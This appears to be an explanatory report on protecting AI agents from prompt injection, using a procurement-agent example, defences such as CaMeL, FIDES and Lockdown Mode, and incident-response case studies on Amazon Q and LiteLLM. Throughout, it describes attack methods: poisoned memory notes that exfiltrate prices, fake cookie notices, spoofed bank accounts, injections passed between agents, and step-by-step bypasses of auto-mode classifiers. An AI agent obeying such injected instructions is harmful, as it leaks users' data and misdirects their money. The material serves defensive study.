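| Model (with extended thinking) | Attempts that succeeded, no added safeguards | Scenarios broken at least once | Attempts that succeeded, auto mode | Scenarios broken at least once |
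|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

The 3.70% is therefore a share of attempts, but the attackers beat the unfiltered Opus 5 in 8.5% of scenarios. The older Opus 4.8 provides better evidence for the filters, because the filters had far more attacks to stop on that model. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2% for similar scenarios. The product always runs at least the input filter, so no customer used it without safeguards.

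The input filter alone did less in Anthropic's other tests. When Opus 5 was writing code, the filter cut successful attempts from 0.56% to 0.18%. When the model was operating a computer's desktop, attacks succeeded in one in 14 scenarios with or without the filter. The action classifier probably accounts for much of the browser result, though the card includes no separate test of it. Filter quality also matters. In an earlier browser test, Anthropic reported that its old safeguards reduced successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while improved ones reduced them to 1.4%.

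Anthropic says the two layers fail independently. There is good reason to expect fewer shared failures because the action classifier can't see the injected text, but an attack made of ordinary-looking steps could get past both. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that a researcher who targeted auto mode in August 2026 got through in three of five runs with steps that each seemed reasonable.

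### Whether input screening is worth having

OpenAI argues that filters placed between an agent and the outside world usually miss fully developed attacks, such as the fake colleague's email about restructuring, because a filter can't check the sender's claims.

The objection holds for the most persuasive attacks, and tests of released detectors support it more broadly. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) found that Prompt Guard 2 caught 53% of injections that activate only on a trigger, at a 1% false alarm rate. In live use, the detector lowered the attack success rate from 34% to 23%.

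But most injections that researchers have found on the public web are crude and copied from a few templates, and a detector that takes a few hundredths of a second can stop many of them. The objection also applies much less to a check on actions, which only has to detect that the assistant is about to, for example, send an employee's address to a server the user never mentioned, not that the text behind the action was deceptive. Similarly, when ChatGPT is about to send information from the conversation to a third party, OpenAI's system asks the user or blocks the transfer. An input filter is worth its small overhead if the false alarms are tolerable and nobody gives the agent more access because the filter is there.

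### What false alarms cost

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters that deliberately blocked almost all biology questions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that even the question "What is protein?" was answered by a weaker model instead. SecurityWeek reported that at most 5% of early sessions triggered such a switch. The founder of a company that routes requests between models told Axios, in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

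In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's rules to specify exempt harmless uses in more detail, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says this cut biology-related switches by about 85%. The company still blocks some requests that are very likely harmless as a safety margin, because it considers missing a weapons request much worse than blocking a harmless one.

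Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing than Fable 5.1, with cybersecurity blocks down about 60% and biology blocks about 40%. It also reports Anthropic's statement that the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, more than half of the earlier blocks added inconvenience but no measurable protection. Anthropic gave only the relative change, so the number of harmless requests that the filters still block is unknown.

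The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens next. Fable's users get an answer from an older model, and in auto mode the agent usually has to retry once. The manufacturer could hold a flagged invoice for a clerk, which would delay payment by perhaps an hour. If the filter silently deleted the invoice instead, the company might not find out until the supplier stopped delivering.

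## Limiting what a deceived model can do

Training and filters stop some attacks but not all, so a company also has to work out what an attacker could do with a deceived model.

Suppose the manufacturer also runs a procurement agent. An employee asks for 500 pumps, and the agent reads suppliers' offers, compares them with the budget and past prices, negotiates by email and places the order. Every supplier can write to this agent and has a reason to influence it.

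### Sources and sinks

OpenAI checks its agents using source-sink analysis, a method from conventional software security. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the system, and a sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party, following a link or using a tool. An attacker needs both, so the company lists the sources and sinks and looks for paths between them.

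The procurement agent's sources include the offers, the suppliers' websites and any notes it saved from earlier offers. Its sinks are outgoing email, web requests and the ordering system. A path from an offer to outgoing email could let a supplier obtain its rivals' prices, and a path to the ordering system could let that supplier sell overpriced pumps.

The company can block an attack path at its source, where the agent reads untrusted content, or at its sink, where the agent takes a harmful action. Sinks are usually easier to control because an offer can contain anything, but the company chooses which tools the agent has. For example, an agent with no email tool can't send email, whatever it has read.

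### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an agent is at risk of data theft if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. He lists 17 products and features in which researchers had found such flaws since 2023. Vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took out. But customers can recreate the problem by connecting several tools, and vendors cannot fix that. A single GitHub connector combined all three parts, because it could open private code, read public reports that anyone can file, and publish changes.

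The trifecta covers only theft. A supplier who wants the agent to buy overpriced pumps doesn't need to get any data out. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more kinds of harm, using these three properties:

- A: the agent processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta wants agents to have no more than two of these three properties in any session. If a task needs all three, a person has to supervise the agent, or some other reliable check has to be in place.

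The procurement agent has all three, so the company would have to remove one.

| Keeps | What the agent does | What the company gives up | What a dishonest supplier can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Reads offers, compares them with the budget and drafts an order for a buyer to send | Automatic negotiation and ordering | Skew the comparison |
| A and C | Reads offers and emails questions to suppliers, without seeing the budget or the ordering system | Comparison with confidential figures, automatic ordering | Waste time, send misleading emails in the company's name |
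| B and C | Orders from a catalogue of prices that staff have already agreed | New offers and new suppliers | Very little, unless it can alter the catalogue |

The same three cuts also break the trifecta, but the two tests sometimes give different results. An agent that reads offers, sees the budget and places orders through a form that can't carry secrets would pass Willison's test but fail Meta's, because placing an order changes something.

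Another problem with the A and C version is that suppliers' offers are confidential as well as untrusted, since rivals would like to see them. An agent that reads two suppliers' offers and can email both suppliers has property B again, so the company would need a separate session for each supplier.

Meta lets an agent change configuration during a session if the change breaks the attacker's path. The procurement agent could search the web for suppliers, then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens the budget. Restoring the connection would be unsafe because the model's input would still contain both the suppliers' text and the budget.

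### Separating the planner from the reader

These rules treat the agent as a single unit, so one bad offer makes everything it does suspect. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the work between two models and a controller, which is ordinary software. If an employee asks for a summary of the latest offer, the system works like this:

1. The controller passes the request to a privileged model, which can use tools but never sees outside text.
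2. The privileged model asks for the latest offer. The controller fetches it, stores it as OFFER1 and gives the privileged model only that name.
3. The privileged model requests a summary of OFFER1. The controller sends the offer to a quarantined model, which has no tools.
4. The controller stores the result as SUMMARY1 and displays it when the privileged model asks.

An instruction hidden in the offer can spoil the summary, but it can't reach the privileged model, which has the tools. Only an answer that the controller can verify, such as one category from a fixed list, may go back to that model.

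Willison called this solution "pretty bad" because it is complicated and makes the assistant worse. A single programming mistake that passes outside text to the privileged model would also undo the protection.

*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains a gap that Google DeepMind researchers later found in the design itself. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model reads the notes to find the address. An attacker who can edit the notes can make the quarantined model return a different address, so that the document goes to the attacker.

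### How CaMeL works

In 2025, Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning". The privileged model sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python, and an interpreter, which is also ordinary software, runs it.

The interpreter also tracks data by attaching two tags to each value, one for where the value came from and one for who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). Before every tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that checks the tool, the values going into it and their tags, then allows or denies the call.

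For the request "order 500 pumps from the cheapest offer in this week's email", the plan might be:

1. Fetch this week's offers.
2. Have the quarantined model extract each supplier's name, unit price and bank account.
3. Select the lowest price.
4. Order 500 pumps from that supplier, payable to that account.

If an offer contains an instruction to email the rivals' prices to its author, no email goes out, because the plan has no step for sending email and the offer can't add one.

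If the offer instead makes the quarantined model return a fraudster's bank account, the account reaches step 4 with a tag showing that it came from an email. Under a policy that accepts only accounts from the company's supplier register, the system will deny the order or ask the employee. If a legitimate plan did include an email to a supplier, a policy could similarly use the reader tag to keep a rival's quote out of it.

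Protection against false bank accounts therefore depends on someone having written the right policy. Willison considers this a serious burden, and the CaMeL paper lists it as a limitation.

### Results on AgentDojo and beyond

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, which puts an agent in simulated banking, travel, chat and office software. The agent's tool calls change the simulated accounts and messages, so researchers can check whether the user's task got done and whether the attacker's did. AgentDojo has 97 user tasks and 629 security cases.

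*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) gives CaMeL's published results. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection covered by its threat model succeeded. It also used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. That seems a reasonable trade-off for an agent that moves money.

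AgentDojo's tasks suit CaMeL, though, because few require the agent to change its plan along the way. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, counted only 6 out of 97. They built 60 tasks that all require such changes and all include helpful instructions in outside text, such as a shop's request to log in first. With no defence and no attack, agents using three commercial models completed 52% to 60% of these tasks. With CaMeL, agents completed none, whichever model they used, and no attack succeeded.

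The test nearly guarantees CaMeL's score of zero, because CaMeL fixes its plan in advance and every task requires a new one. The researchers also told the agents never to ask the user for confirmation, though a real product would probably do so in many of these cases. The result still shows that CaMeL is the wrong design for open-ended work. DRIFT, which starts with a plan but lets a model approve changes to it, completed 30% to 37% of the tasks with the same commercial models. Attacks on it succeeded in about 1% to 3% of cases, compared with 12% to 38% without a defence.

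Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *AutoDojo*, using attacks that a language model revised after each failure. CaMeL was the most effective of ten defences overall, but it reduced the number of completed tasks more than any other defence on four of the five models tested.

### What later versions changed

CaMeL checks each tool call only when the program reaches it, so a plan that lacks a required approval can run for a long time before failing at the last step. CaMeLoT checks the entire plan before any tool runs. It maps every path the program could take, then uses verification software to check those paths against rules such as "no order without budget approval". If a path breaks a rule, the planner receives that path as feedback and tries again. The map includes some paths that the program would never take, so CaMeLoT sometimes rejects safe plans.

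Agents can also pass injections to each other when they delegate work. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The coordinating agent put the summary, which contained an injection from the database, into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as a trusted instruction, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

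Their version, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The last improvement is small, but an attacker who knows about the gap between agents can target it.

Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking are harder still to protect this way, because the planner isn't allowed to see the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner prepare for whatever the screen might show. The average plan had about 40 branches, compared with 4 on AgentDojo. Agents built this way kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

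It also created a new weakness. Plans for web tasks usually include a step for closing cookie notices, so the researchers put a fake notice inside an advertisement. The agent clicked it and went to the attacker's site without departing from its plan.

### What still gets through

A supplier can lie in its offer. If it quotes $40 per pump and leaves out a compulsory $30 fee, CaMeL will extract the $40, find the lowest price and order from the wrong supplier. No policy would block the order, because prices are supposed to come from offers. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's designers explicitly excluded attacks whose only result is misleading text, such as a false summary. This is a large exclusion for a procurement agent, because a supplier can gain as much from a biased recommendation that the buyer accepts as from a hijacked order. Having the buyer read the original text of the winning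 offer would help.

Information can also leak through a program's behaviour. If an attacker can cause an error only when a secret has a certain value, the attacker learns something about the secret by seeing whether the next step happens. The CaMeL paper demonstrates one leak through errors and another through indirect dependencies between values.

The tags can be wrong from the start. An employee who pastes a supplier's text into a request has marked it as trusted.

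Some requests let outside text determine what the model does, such as "do whatever the supplier's registration email asks". Ma and colleagues found that injections against an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent succeeded 87.5% of the time for requests like this, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for two more specific kinds of request. Employees can therefore reduce the risk by naming the action they want.

### Whether CaMeL has reached products

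In a sponsored SC World article written after April 2026, a Sophos employee said that no mainstream agent software had adopted CaMeL or the Dual LLM pattern. The examples include Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot's agent and Gemini CLI.

Microsoft has come closest. Its *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that its Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers, now includes FIDES. Like CaMeL, FIDES labels data by trustworthiness and confidentiality, and checks the labels before a sensitive tool runs. By default, it also hides untrusted text from the main model and sends it to a quarantined one. Unlike CaMeL, it lets the main model choose each step as it goes.

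Microsoft's example is an agent that reads public bug reports. If a report causes the agent to open a file of passwords, FIDES marks the session as private and blocks the agent from posting a public comment. But FIDES is experimental, and developers have to switch it on. If they forget to label a tool, FIDES also treats its data as trusted and public, which is a dangerous default.

Google's Chrome browser uses a separate model to approve or veto each action its agent proposes, as Parker (2025) describes in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*. This model sees only a description of the action, not the web page. Parker says CaMeL and the Dual LLM pattern partly inspired it, but Chrome's planning model still reads the page, so the design is closer to the action checks in Claude Code than to CaMeL. Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, describes the same arrangement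 for businesses in August 2026.

By late 2026, a company could use Microsoft's toolkit to build an agent with a design like CaMeL's, but it probably couldn't buy a mainstream agent that already worked that way.

### Permissions, sandboxes and spending limits

Most companies will rely on simpler controls, such as least privilege, which means giving the agent only the access its job requires. The procurement agent needs access to the mailbox that receives offers but not to the rest of the company's email. It should be able to create orders but not edit the supplier register.

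A system called Progent automates this by having a model write the permissions for each task and ordinary software enforce them. In a test by Narisetty and colleagues with a small open model, Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 25.8% to 4.2%. But the agent completed only 27% of tasks under attack, down from 45%, and needed about 15 times as many model calls. Permissions written once by hand seem better for a job that rarely changes.

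A sandbox restricts the files, programs and network connections an agent can reach. According to SC World, most agent software includes one, but it is often off by default. A sandbox also can't stop an agent from misusing things it legitimately needs. If the agent holds a password and can reach the internet, it can leak the password.

The company can keep the password in a separate program that contacts the ordering system for the agent. That program should offer only fixed operations, such as "create order", and let the agent fill in the details. If the agent can write the whole network request, an attacker may be able to send the request and the password to another server.

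Spending limits cap the loss however good the attack is. A $5,000 limit per order achieves little by itself, because a deceived agent can place 20 orders. If the company adds a daily limit of $20,000 and notices the fraud within three days, it can't lose more than $60,000. The ordering system has to enforce both limits, since a deceived model can't be trusted to track its own spending.

### Restricting where data can go

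Network restrictions limit the sites an agent can contact. Chrome's design limits its agent to sites relevant to the task. Chrome also checks that any web address the model writes is a known public one, because an address can carry stolen data. But a list of approved sites is only as safe as the most permissive service on it. In the EchoLeak attack, the stolen data left through an approved Microsoft service.

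OpenAI's Safe Url checks the information leaving a ChatGPT conversation instead of the destination. When it requests the user's permission, it displays exactly what would be sent. When it blocks a transfer, it instructs the agent to find another way. It also covers page visits in the Atlas browser and in Deep Research, ChatGPT's tool for long research tasks.

Lockdown Mode is much stricter. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it in February for business, education and healthcare plans, and OpenAI extended it to personal and small-business accounts in June. It disables or limits these features:

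- live web access, leaving only stored copies of pages
- images in responses
- Deep Research, including shopping research
- Agent Mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks online
- network access from Canvas, the editor for documents and code
- live connections to other services
- file downloads

An attacker could use any of these to send stolen data out, as EchoLeak did with an image. Administrators of workplace accounts can still allow particular apps and particular actions within them.

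Lockdown Mode doesn't stop injections, so a dishonest offer could still skew a comparison. In Meta's terms, it roughly keeps A and B and gives up C. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* quotes OpenAI's warning that data could still escape through enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features or new techniques. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, approves of the design but points out that it implies ChatGPT's normal settings don't give robust protection against a determined data thief.

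### Human approval

Nearly all of these designs resort to asking a person for approval. Willison predicted in 2023 that users would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible. The 93% approval rate in Claude Code is consistent with that, although most of those requests were probably harmless. Willison reports in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that Anthropic made its filter-based auto mode the default on several of Claude Code's plans in 2026.

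If the procurement agent places 200 orders a day and a buyer needs three minutes to check each one, checking them all takes ten hours. If only 10 orders a day involve a new supplier or exceed $5,000, checking just those takes half an hour. FIDES could easily produce too many approval requests, because a single untrusted offer makes the rest of the session untrusted unless the developer removes it.

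The approval request should also give the buyer enough information to judge the order, such as the fact that the bank account came from an email and differs from the one on file. A buyer who sees only "approve this order?" has to trust the agent. Ordinary software should generate the request from the actual order, because an attacker who has deceived the model can also influence any explanation it writes.

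Some actions should require the user's approval every time. Chrome asks before its agent opens a banking or medical site, signs in with a saved password, makes a purchase or sends a message.

### Whether the limits make agents useless

Companies buy agents to read outside information, combine it with their own and act on the result, but these rules forbid that combination. The SC World article accepts this objection and says that pilot projects have failed because companies constrained their agents too much. AgentDyn's results support the objection for open-ended work.

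The objection is much weaker for routine work. An agent that matches invoices to purchase orders follows the same few steps every time, so it loses little usefulness when its plan is fixed in advance. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (2025) examines ten applications, from simple assistants to software engineering agents, and argues that each can be meaningfully protected without losing too much usefulness. The loss may also be shrinking as models improve, since Peters-Gill and colleagues found that multi-CaMeL interfered less with more capable models, and only modestly with the strongest.

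A company could instead rely on a model trained to resist attacks and leave it unrestricted. On AgentDyn, a version of Meta's Llama model trained with SecAlign completed 55% of tasks when nobody attacked it, but attacks succeeded 9% of the time. That attack success rate might be tolerable for an agent that organises a calendar, but not for one that spends money.

The manufacturer can set different limits for different orders. Its agent could compare all offers and draft all orders, but automatically send only those that go to approved suppliers, use their registered accounts and fall below the spending limits. A buyer would handle the rest. The company would give up having an agent that knows its budget negotiate automatically with unknown suppliers, but a deceived agent could do some of the worst damage in those negotiations.

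## Detecting an attack, restoring service and repairing the weakness

Suppose the manufacturer lets its procurement agent negotiate with unknown suppliers anyway. On Monday, an attacker uses an offer to trick the agent into saving to memory an instruction to copy every price comparison to an outside "benchmarking" address. The agent follows the instruction for two days. On Wednesday, a supplier phones to ask how a rival undercut its confidential quote by one dollar.

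The company now has to stop the agent, work out what it did, restore what it can and fix the weakness. Security teams have worked in roughly this order for decades. In NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026), a set of abstracts from the May workshop, Robert Saul, who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services (AWS), argues that AI incidents need the same planning cycle applied to new assets and new kinds of failure. Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity agrees, but thinks each stage has a weak point that agents make much worse.

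### Noticing the attack

An ordinary intrusion often leaves traces that monitoring software can recognise, such as an unfamiliar program. The procurement agent, however, only sent emails from its own account, which is part of its job. The consultancy RockCyber points out that network and device monitoring can't detect a prompt injection, because it happens inside the model's input.

Watching the agent's actions would have worked better. An alert for emails to addresses outside the supplier register would have gone off on Monday. So would an alert for any note the agent saves right after reading an outside document.

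The first sign of an attack is often a person noticing what looks like a bug. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) cites an analysis of 169 publicly reported AI failures between 1988 and 2021, 95% of which involved no attacker. The share without an attacker is probably lower for agents that read strangers' emails, but the overall figure helps explain why a team might spend the first hours of an attack looking for an ordinary fault.

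Attacks on a fraud detector can take longer to notice. The detector labels a fraudulent payment as legitimate, and the bank may not find out until the customer complains weeks later.

### Stopping the agent and revoking its access

Shutting the agent down and wiping its memory could destroy the evidence. *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), advises copying the evidence, including the state of the document store, before containing the attack. If the agent is still leaking prices, however, it makes more sense to switch off its email and ordering tools first, which stops the harm and leaves the memory intact for copying.

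Stopping an agent halfway through a task can also cause problems. The agent may have placed an order but not recorded it, which could lead a buyer to order the same pumps again. Saul lists stopping an agent mid-task among the harder decisions, along with isolating a document store that other systems depend on.

The team then has to revoke the agent's credentials, which are its passwords and access keys. Closing the agent's chat window doesn't cancel a key that a connector has stored, and the agent may have passed work to other agents that hold their own keys. Lambros argues that containment has to target the agent's permissions, whereas conventional teams cut off part of the network. Revoking the keys is much quicker if the company has already put them in a separate program. The company should also replace any key the agent could read, since the attacker may have a copy.

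CoSAI recommends resetting the memory of an assistant that has one, quarantining the data source of a system that retrieves documents, and disabling an agent's tools. For a basic chatbot, it suggests lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. This seems unlikely to help much, because a model that always picks the most likely token may follow a strong injection more consistently.

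### Finding out what the agent read and did

A normal mail log would show that the agent emailed the outside address at 10:14 on Monday, but not why. To trace the email back to the offer, investigators need:

- the user's request and the system prompt in force at the time
- the passages and memory notes that the software added to the input
- the model's exact version, settings and raw output
- every tool call, with the details the agent filled in and the result
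- every change to the memory
- a session number that connects all of these, with times and accounts

Many companies don't have these records. In his workshop abstract, James Perry, who leads incident response at CrowdStrike, describes AI infrastructure as short-lived and often unlogged.

Investigators can often reproduce a failure in ordinary software by repeating the input. A language model may respond differently each time, and the provider may have changed the model since the incident. CoSAI therefore wants companies to keep the raw outputs.

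Failing to reproduce an attack also proves little. If an injection works 10% of the time and runs are independent, 20 replays will all fail about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). The team would need 29 failures in a row to bring that chance below 5%. The same problem arises when the team tests whether a repair has stopped the attack.

These logs contain confidential prices, so the company has to restrict who can read them and decide how long to keep them. They also contain the attacker's text, so an investigator who asks an AI tool to summarise them exposes that tool to the injection. CoSAI recommends running such tools in isolation.

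Once investigators find the bad offer, they have to look for everything it influenced. That includes every session that loaded the note, every email and order from those sessions, and any work the agent passed to other systems.

### What the company can roll back

| What the attack affected | How to restore it | What the company can't undo |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Return to an earlier version, if the provider still offers it | Outputs people have already used |
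| Instructions | Restore the last good copy | Actions taken under the bad ones |
| Document index | Delete the bad document and rebuild the index | Decisions based on it |
| Memory | Restore a copy from before the attack | The loss of useful notes saved since |
| Business records | Restore a backup or correct each entry | Decisions based on false records |
| Leaked passwords and keys | Replace them, so the stolen copies stop working | Whatever the thief did with them first |
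| Leaked prices or personal data | No way to restore secrecy | The leak itself |
| Sent emails | Send a correction | The recipient has read the original |
| Payments and orders | Ask the bank or supplier to cancel quickly | Money the thief has already moved on |

The manufacturer can restore almost everything inside its own systems. But the rival still knows the prices, so the manufacturer may have to warn its suppliers and ask for new quotes.

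Restoring the agent in the wrong order can restart the attack. If the team deletes the note but leaves the offer in the mailbox, the agent may read the offer on Thursday and save the same note again. Even if the team deletes the offer, copies can remain in the search index, because retrieval software usually splits documents into passages and stores each one with an embedding, a list of numbers used for searching. CoSAI recommends removing the poisoned data and rebuilding the embeddings.

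The safest order is to clean the mailbox and other sources, then the index, then the memory, and only then restart the agent. Tuesday's backup also contains the note, so the team has to restore Sunday's. It can only know this if the logs record when the attack began.

If a fraudster poisoned a bank's fraud detector by building up a false history over six months, last month's version of the model learned from that history too. The bank has to remove the false records, retrain the model and test the new version before using it.

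### Working without the model

Brennen, who works for the US government-backed investor In-Q-Tel, warns that finding the cause of an AI incident can take weeks. She recommends planning, before any system is deployed, what to do with it during the investigation.

The manufacturer could fall back on staff, fixed rules or a simpler model that only drafts orders. A simpler language model is a poor choice if it reads the same documents with the same tools, because it may follow the same injection, and small models tend to be worse at resisting injections. Fixed rules are safer; for instance, the ordering system could automatically reorder parts from a catalogue of agreed prices and reject everything else. A bank could return to an older fraud model and hold all large transfers to new recipients.

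Staff can handle exceptions, but may not have time for all of them. If the agent normally places 200 orders a day and a buyer needs 15 minutes to place one by hand, the work takes 50 hours a day, more than six buyers can do in eight-hour shifts. If only 30 orders are urgent, one buyer can place them in seven and a half hours. The company should decide what counts as urgent before an incident.

The agent should also return to service in stages. It could start by reading and comparing offers, then draft orders for a buyer, and regain its ordering tool only after the team has replayed the attack and monitored its normal work for a while.

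### Amazon Q, July 2025

The destructive instructions that an attacker got into Amazon Q, an extension for programmers' editors, told the assistant to wipe the user's files and cloud resources. Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* pieces the sequence together from public records of the code. Times are in UTC:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 July, 20:10 | The attacker puts the malicious prompt in a file in the extension's public code |
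| 13 July, 20:30 | The attacker changes the packaging script to include that file, but only in production builds, so tests won't reveal it |
| 17 July, 20:29 | Amazon releases version 1.84.0 with the malicious code |
| 18 July, 23:21 | Developers remove the attacker's change to the script |
| 19 July, 03:58 | Amazon releases the clean version 1.85.0 |
| 23 July, 14:02 | 404 Media publishes the story |

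The clean version came about 31 hours after the bad one. But the code had gone unnoticed for four days before the release, and customers got no public notice for more than four days after the fix.

AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) confirms that the build system held an access token with more permissions than it needed, and that the attacker used it to add the code. AWS replaced the credentials, removed the code, released version 1.85.0 and withdrew 1.84.0. It also told customers to stop using 1.84.0, since withdrawing it didn't remove installed copies.

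AWS found that a syntax error had kept the malicious code from running. According to SC Media, the attacker claimed to have broken the code deliberately, as a warning. Either way, customers were safe because of the attacker's mistake or restraint, not because of Amazon's checks.

AWS's first public account was also too optimistic. In a reposted copy of the original bulletin, AWS said that someone had "attempted" a code change and that no end users were affected. In the current version, updated two days later, AWS acknowledges that customers received the code. Early statements about an incident often need correcting, so a company that relies on one should check for updates.

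### LiteLLM, March 2026

LiteLLM, a library that connects applications to many providers' models, often holds the keys to all of them. On 24 March 2026 attackers uploaded two malicious versions directly to PyPI, the public index from which programmers install Python software. The malicious code stole passwords and keys from any computer that ran it. The library's public source code stayed clean, so reading it would not have revealed the attack.

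An engineer at the research company FutureSearch found the malware when his laptop froze. FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* includes his log, which fits closely with PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). Times are again in UTC:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:39 | Attackers upload version 1.82.7 |
| 10:52 | They upload version 1.82.8 |
| 10:58 | The engineer's code editor installs 1.82.8 because another tool depends on LiteLLM |
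| 11:09 | He forces a restart after the malware starts 11,000 processes |
| 11:40 | He identifies the malware |
| 11:58 | He confirms that PyPI is still distributing it and reports it |
| About 13:11 | PyPI quarantines the package |
| 30 March | LiteLLM has a clean new version, 1.83.0, available |

Published accounts disagree about how long the malware was available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, while an NHS Digital alert gives a quarantine time of 13:38, which would mean three hours. PyPI reports 2 hours and 32 minutes, and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figures are the most reliable because it runs the index, and because it received its first report 79 minutes after the upload, exactly when the engineer sent one according to his log.

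The widely quoted figure of 47,000 downloads comes from FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*, which counted 46,996 over 46 minutes on the assumption that PyPI had acted by 11:25. The company's own log shows the package still available half an hour later. Download totals are not counts of victims, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly and the code in 1.82.7 ran only in programs that used one part of the library.

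The engineer noticed the attack only because a bug made the malware copy itself endlessly. A better-written version could have gone unnoticed for much longer. He investigated with Anthropic's Claude Code, which at first attributed the strange processes to a runaway coding session, not malware. It found the real cause 27 minutes into the investigation, after he kept questioning it. He later deleted the malicious files, but then reopened his editor and triggered the package again. A poisoned memory note can return from the mailbox in a similar way.

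Removing the package from PyPI didn't revoke the stolen keys. The official advisory, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), tells anyone who ran the software to assume the attackers have every credential it could access, and to replace them all.

*Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) traces the attack to a compromised version of Trivy, a security scanner. LiteLLM's build system ran it automatically in the environment that held the long-lived keys for publishing releases. The company replaced its keys, paused releases and checked its previous 20 versions. It also began running tests, scans and publishing in separate environments, moving to short-lived keys and signing its releases so that users can verify them.

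Customers could have avoided the malware by specifying which version of LiteLLM to install. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the latest version. It also recommends a "cooldown", a setting that ignores any release less than, say, three days old. Three days would have been enough here, but a cooldown would delay urgent security fixes unless the company exempts them.

### Fixing one attack or the whole class

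A patch can stop one attack without fixing the weakness that made it possible. If the manufacturer blocks the dishonest supplier's address and filters out the wording of its offer, another supplier can try the same trick in different words. To deal with the whole class of attack, the manufacturer could stop the agent from saving notes in any session where it has read outside text, and let it email only registered suppliers. The agent would then remember less about its negotiations, which is a real drawback but probably a tolerable one.

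Amazon made a broader repair of this kind to a different product, Amazon Q for Business, in January 2024. An injection could make the assistant write a link that carried a user's chat history to an attacker's site. Willison (2024) explains in *AWS Fixes Data Exfiltration Attack Angle in Amazon Q for Business* that Amazon stopped the assistant from producing links at all. Willison thought Microsoft used the same defence. A year later EchoLeak got past Microsoft's link remover, so even a broad rule works only if the software detects every case it should cover.

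Replacing the access token closed the route into the Amazon Q coding extension, but there were other ways to make the assistant run an attacker's commands. In October 2025, AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) described injections hidden in files that could trigger some commands without the user's approval. The following June, AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) reported another flaw, in which commands in a malicious project's settings could run once the user had opened and trusted the project. AWS had to fix each flaw separately because the causes differ. Running the assistant's commands in a sandbox without the programmer's keys would limit the damage from all three kinds of attack.

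### Google's cycle of attacks and repairs

Google applies quick patches to Workspace, which includes Gmail and Docs, while it works on broader repairs. Staff reproduce each new injection, check whether they have seen it before, classify its method and effect, and assign it to someone. According to Gavish, they can then block it with a "point fix", such as a rule that removes a particular pattern. This only requires changing settings, so it takes effect faster than retraining a model.

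For the slower work, Google retrains its filters on some of the attack variants it has generated and keeps others for testing. It also rewrites the instructions for defences that rely on language models. Finally, it simulates attacks on the finished products with and without each new defence to measure the defence's effect.

This is a sensible way to turn one discovery into protection against many similar attacks. However, the test variants come from the same known attacks as the training variants, so a good result doesn't show that Google could stop a new kind of attack. The only figure Gavish gives for this work, a 75% boost in generating synthetic data, measures data production, not safety.

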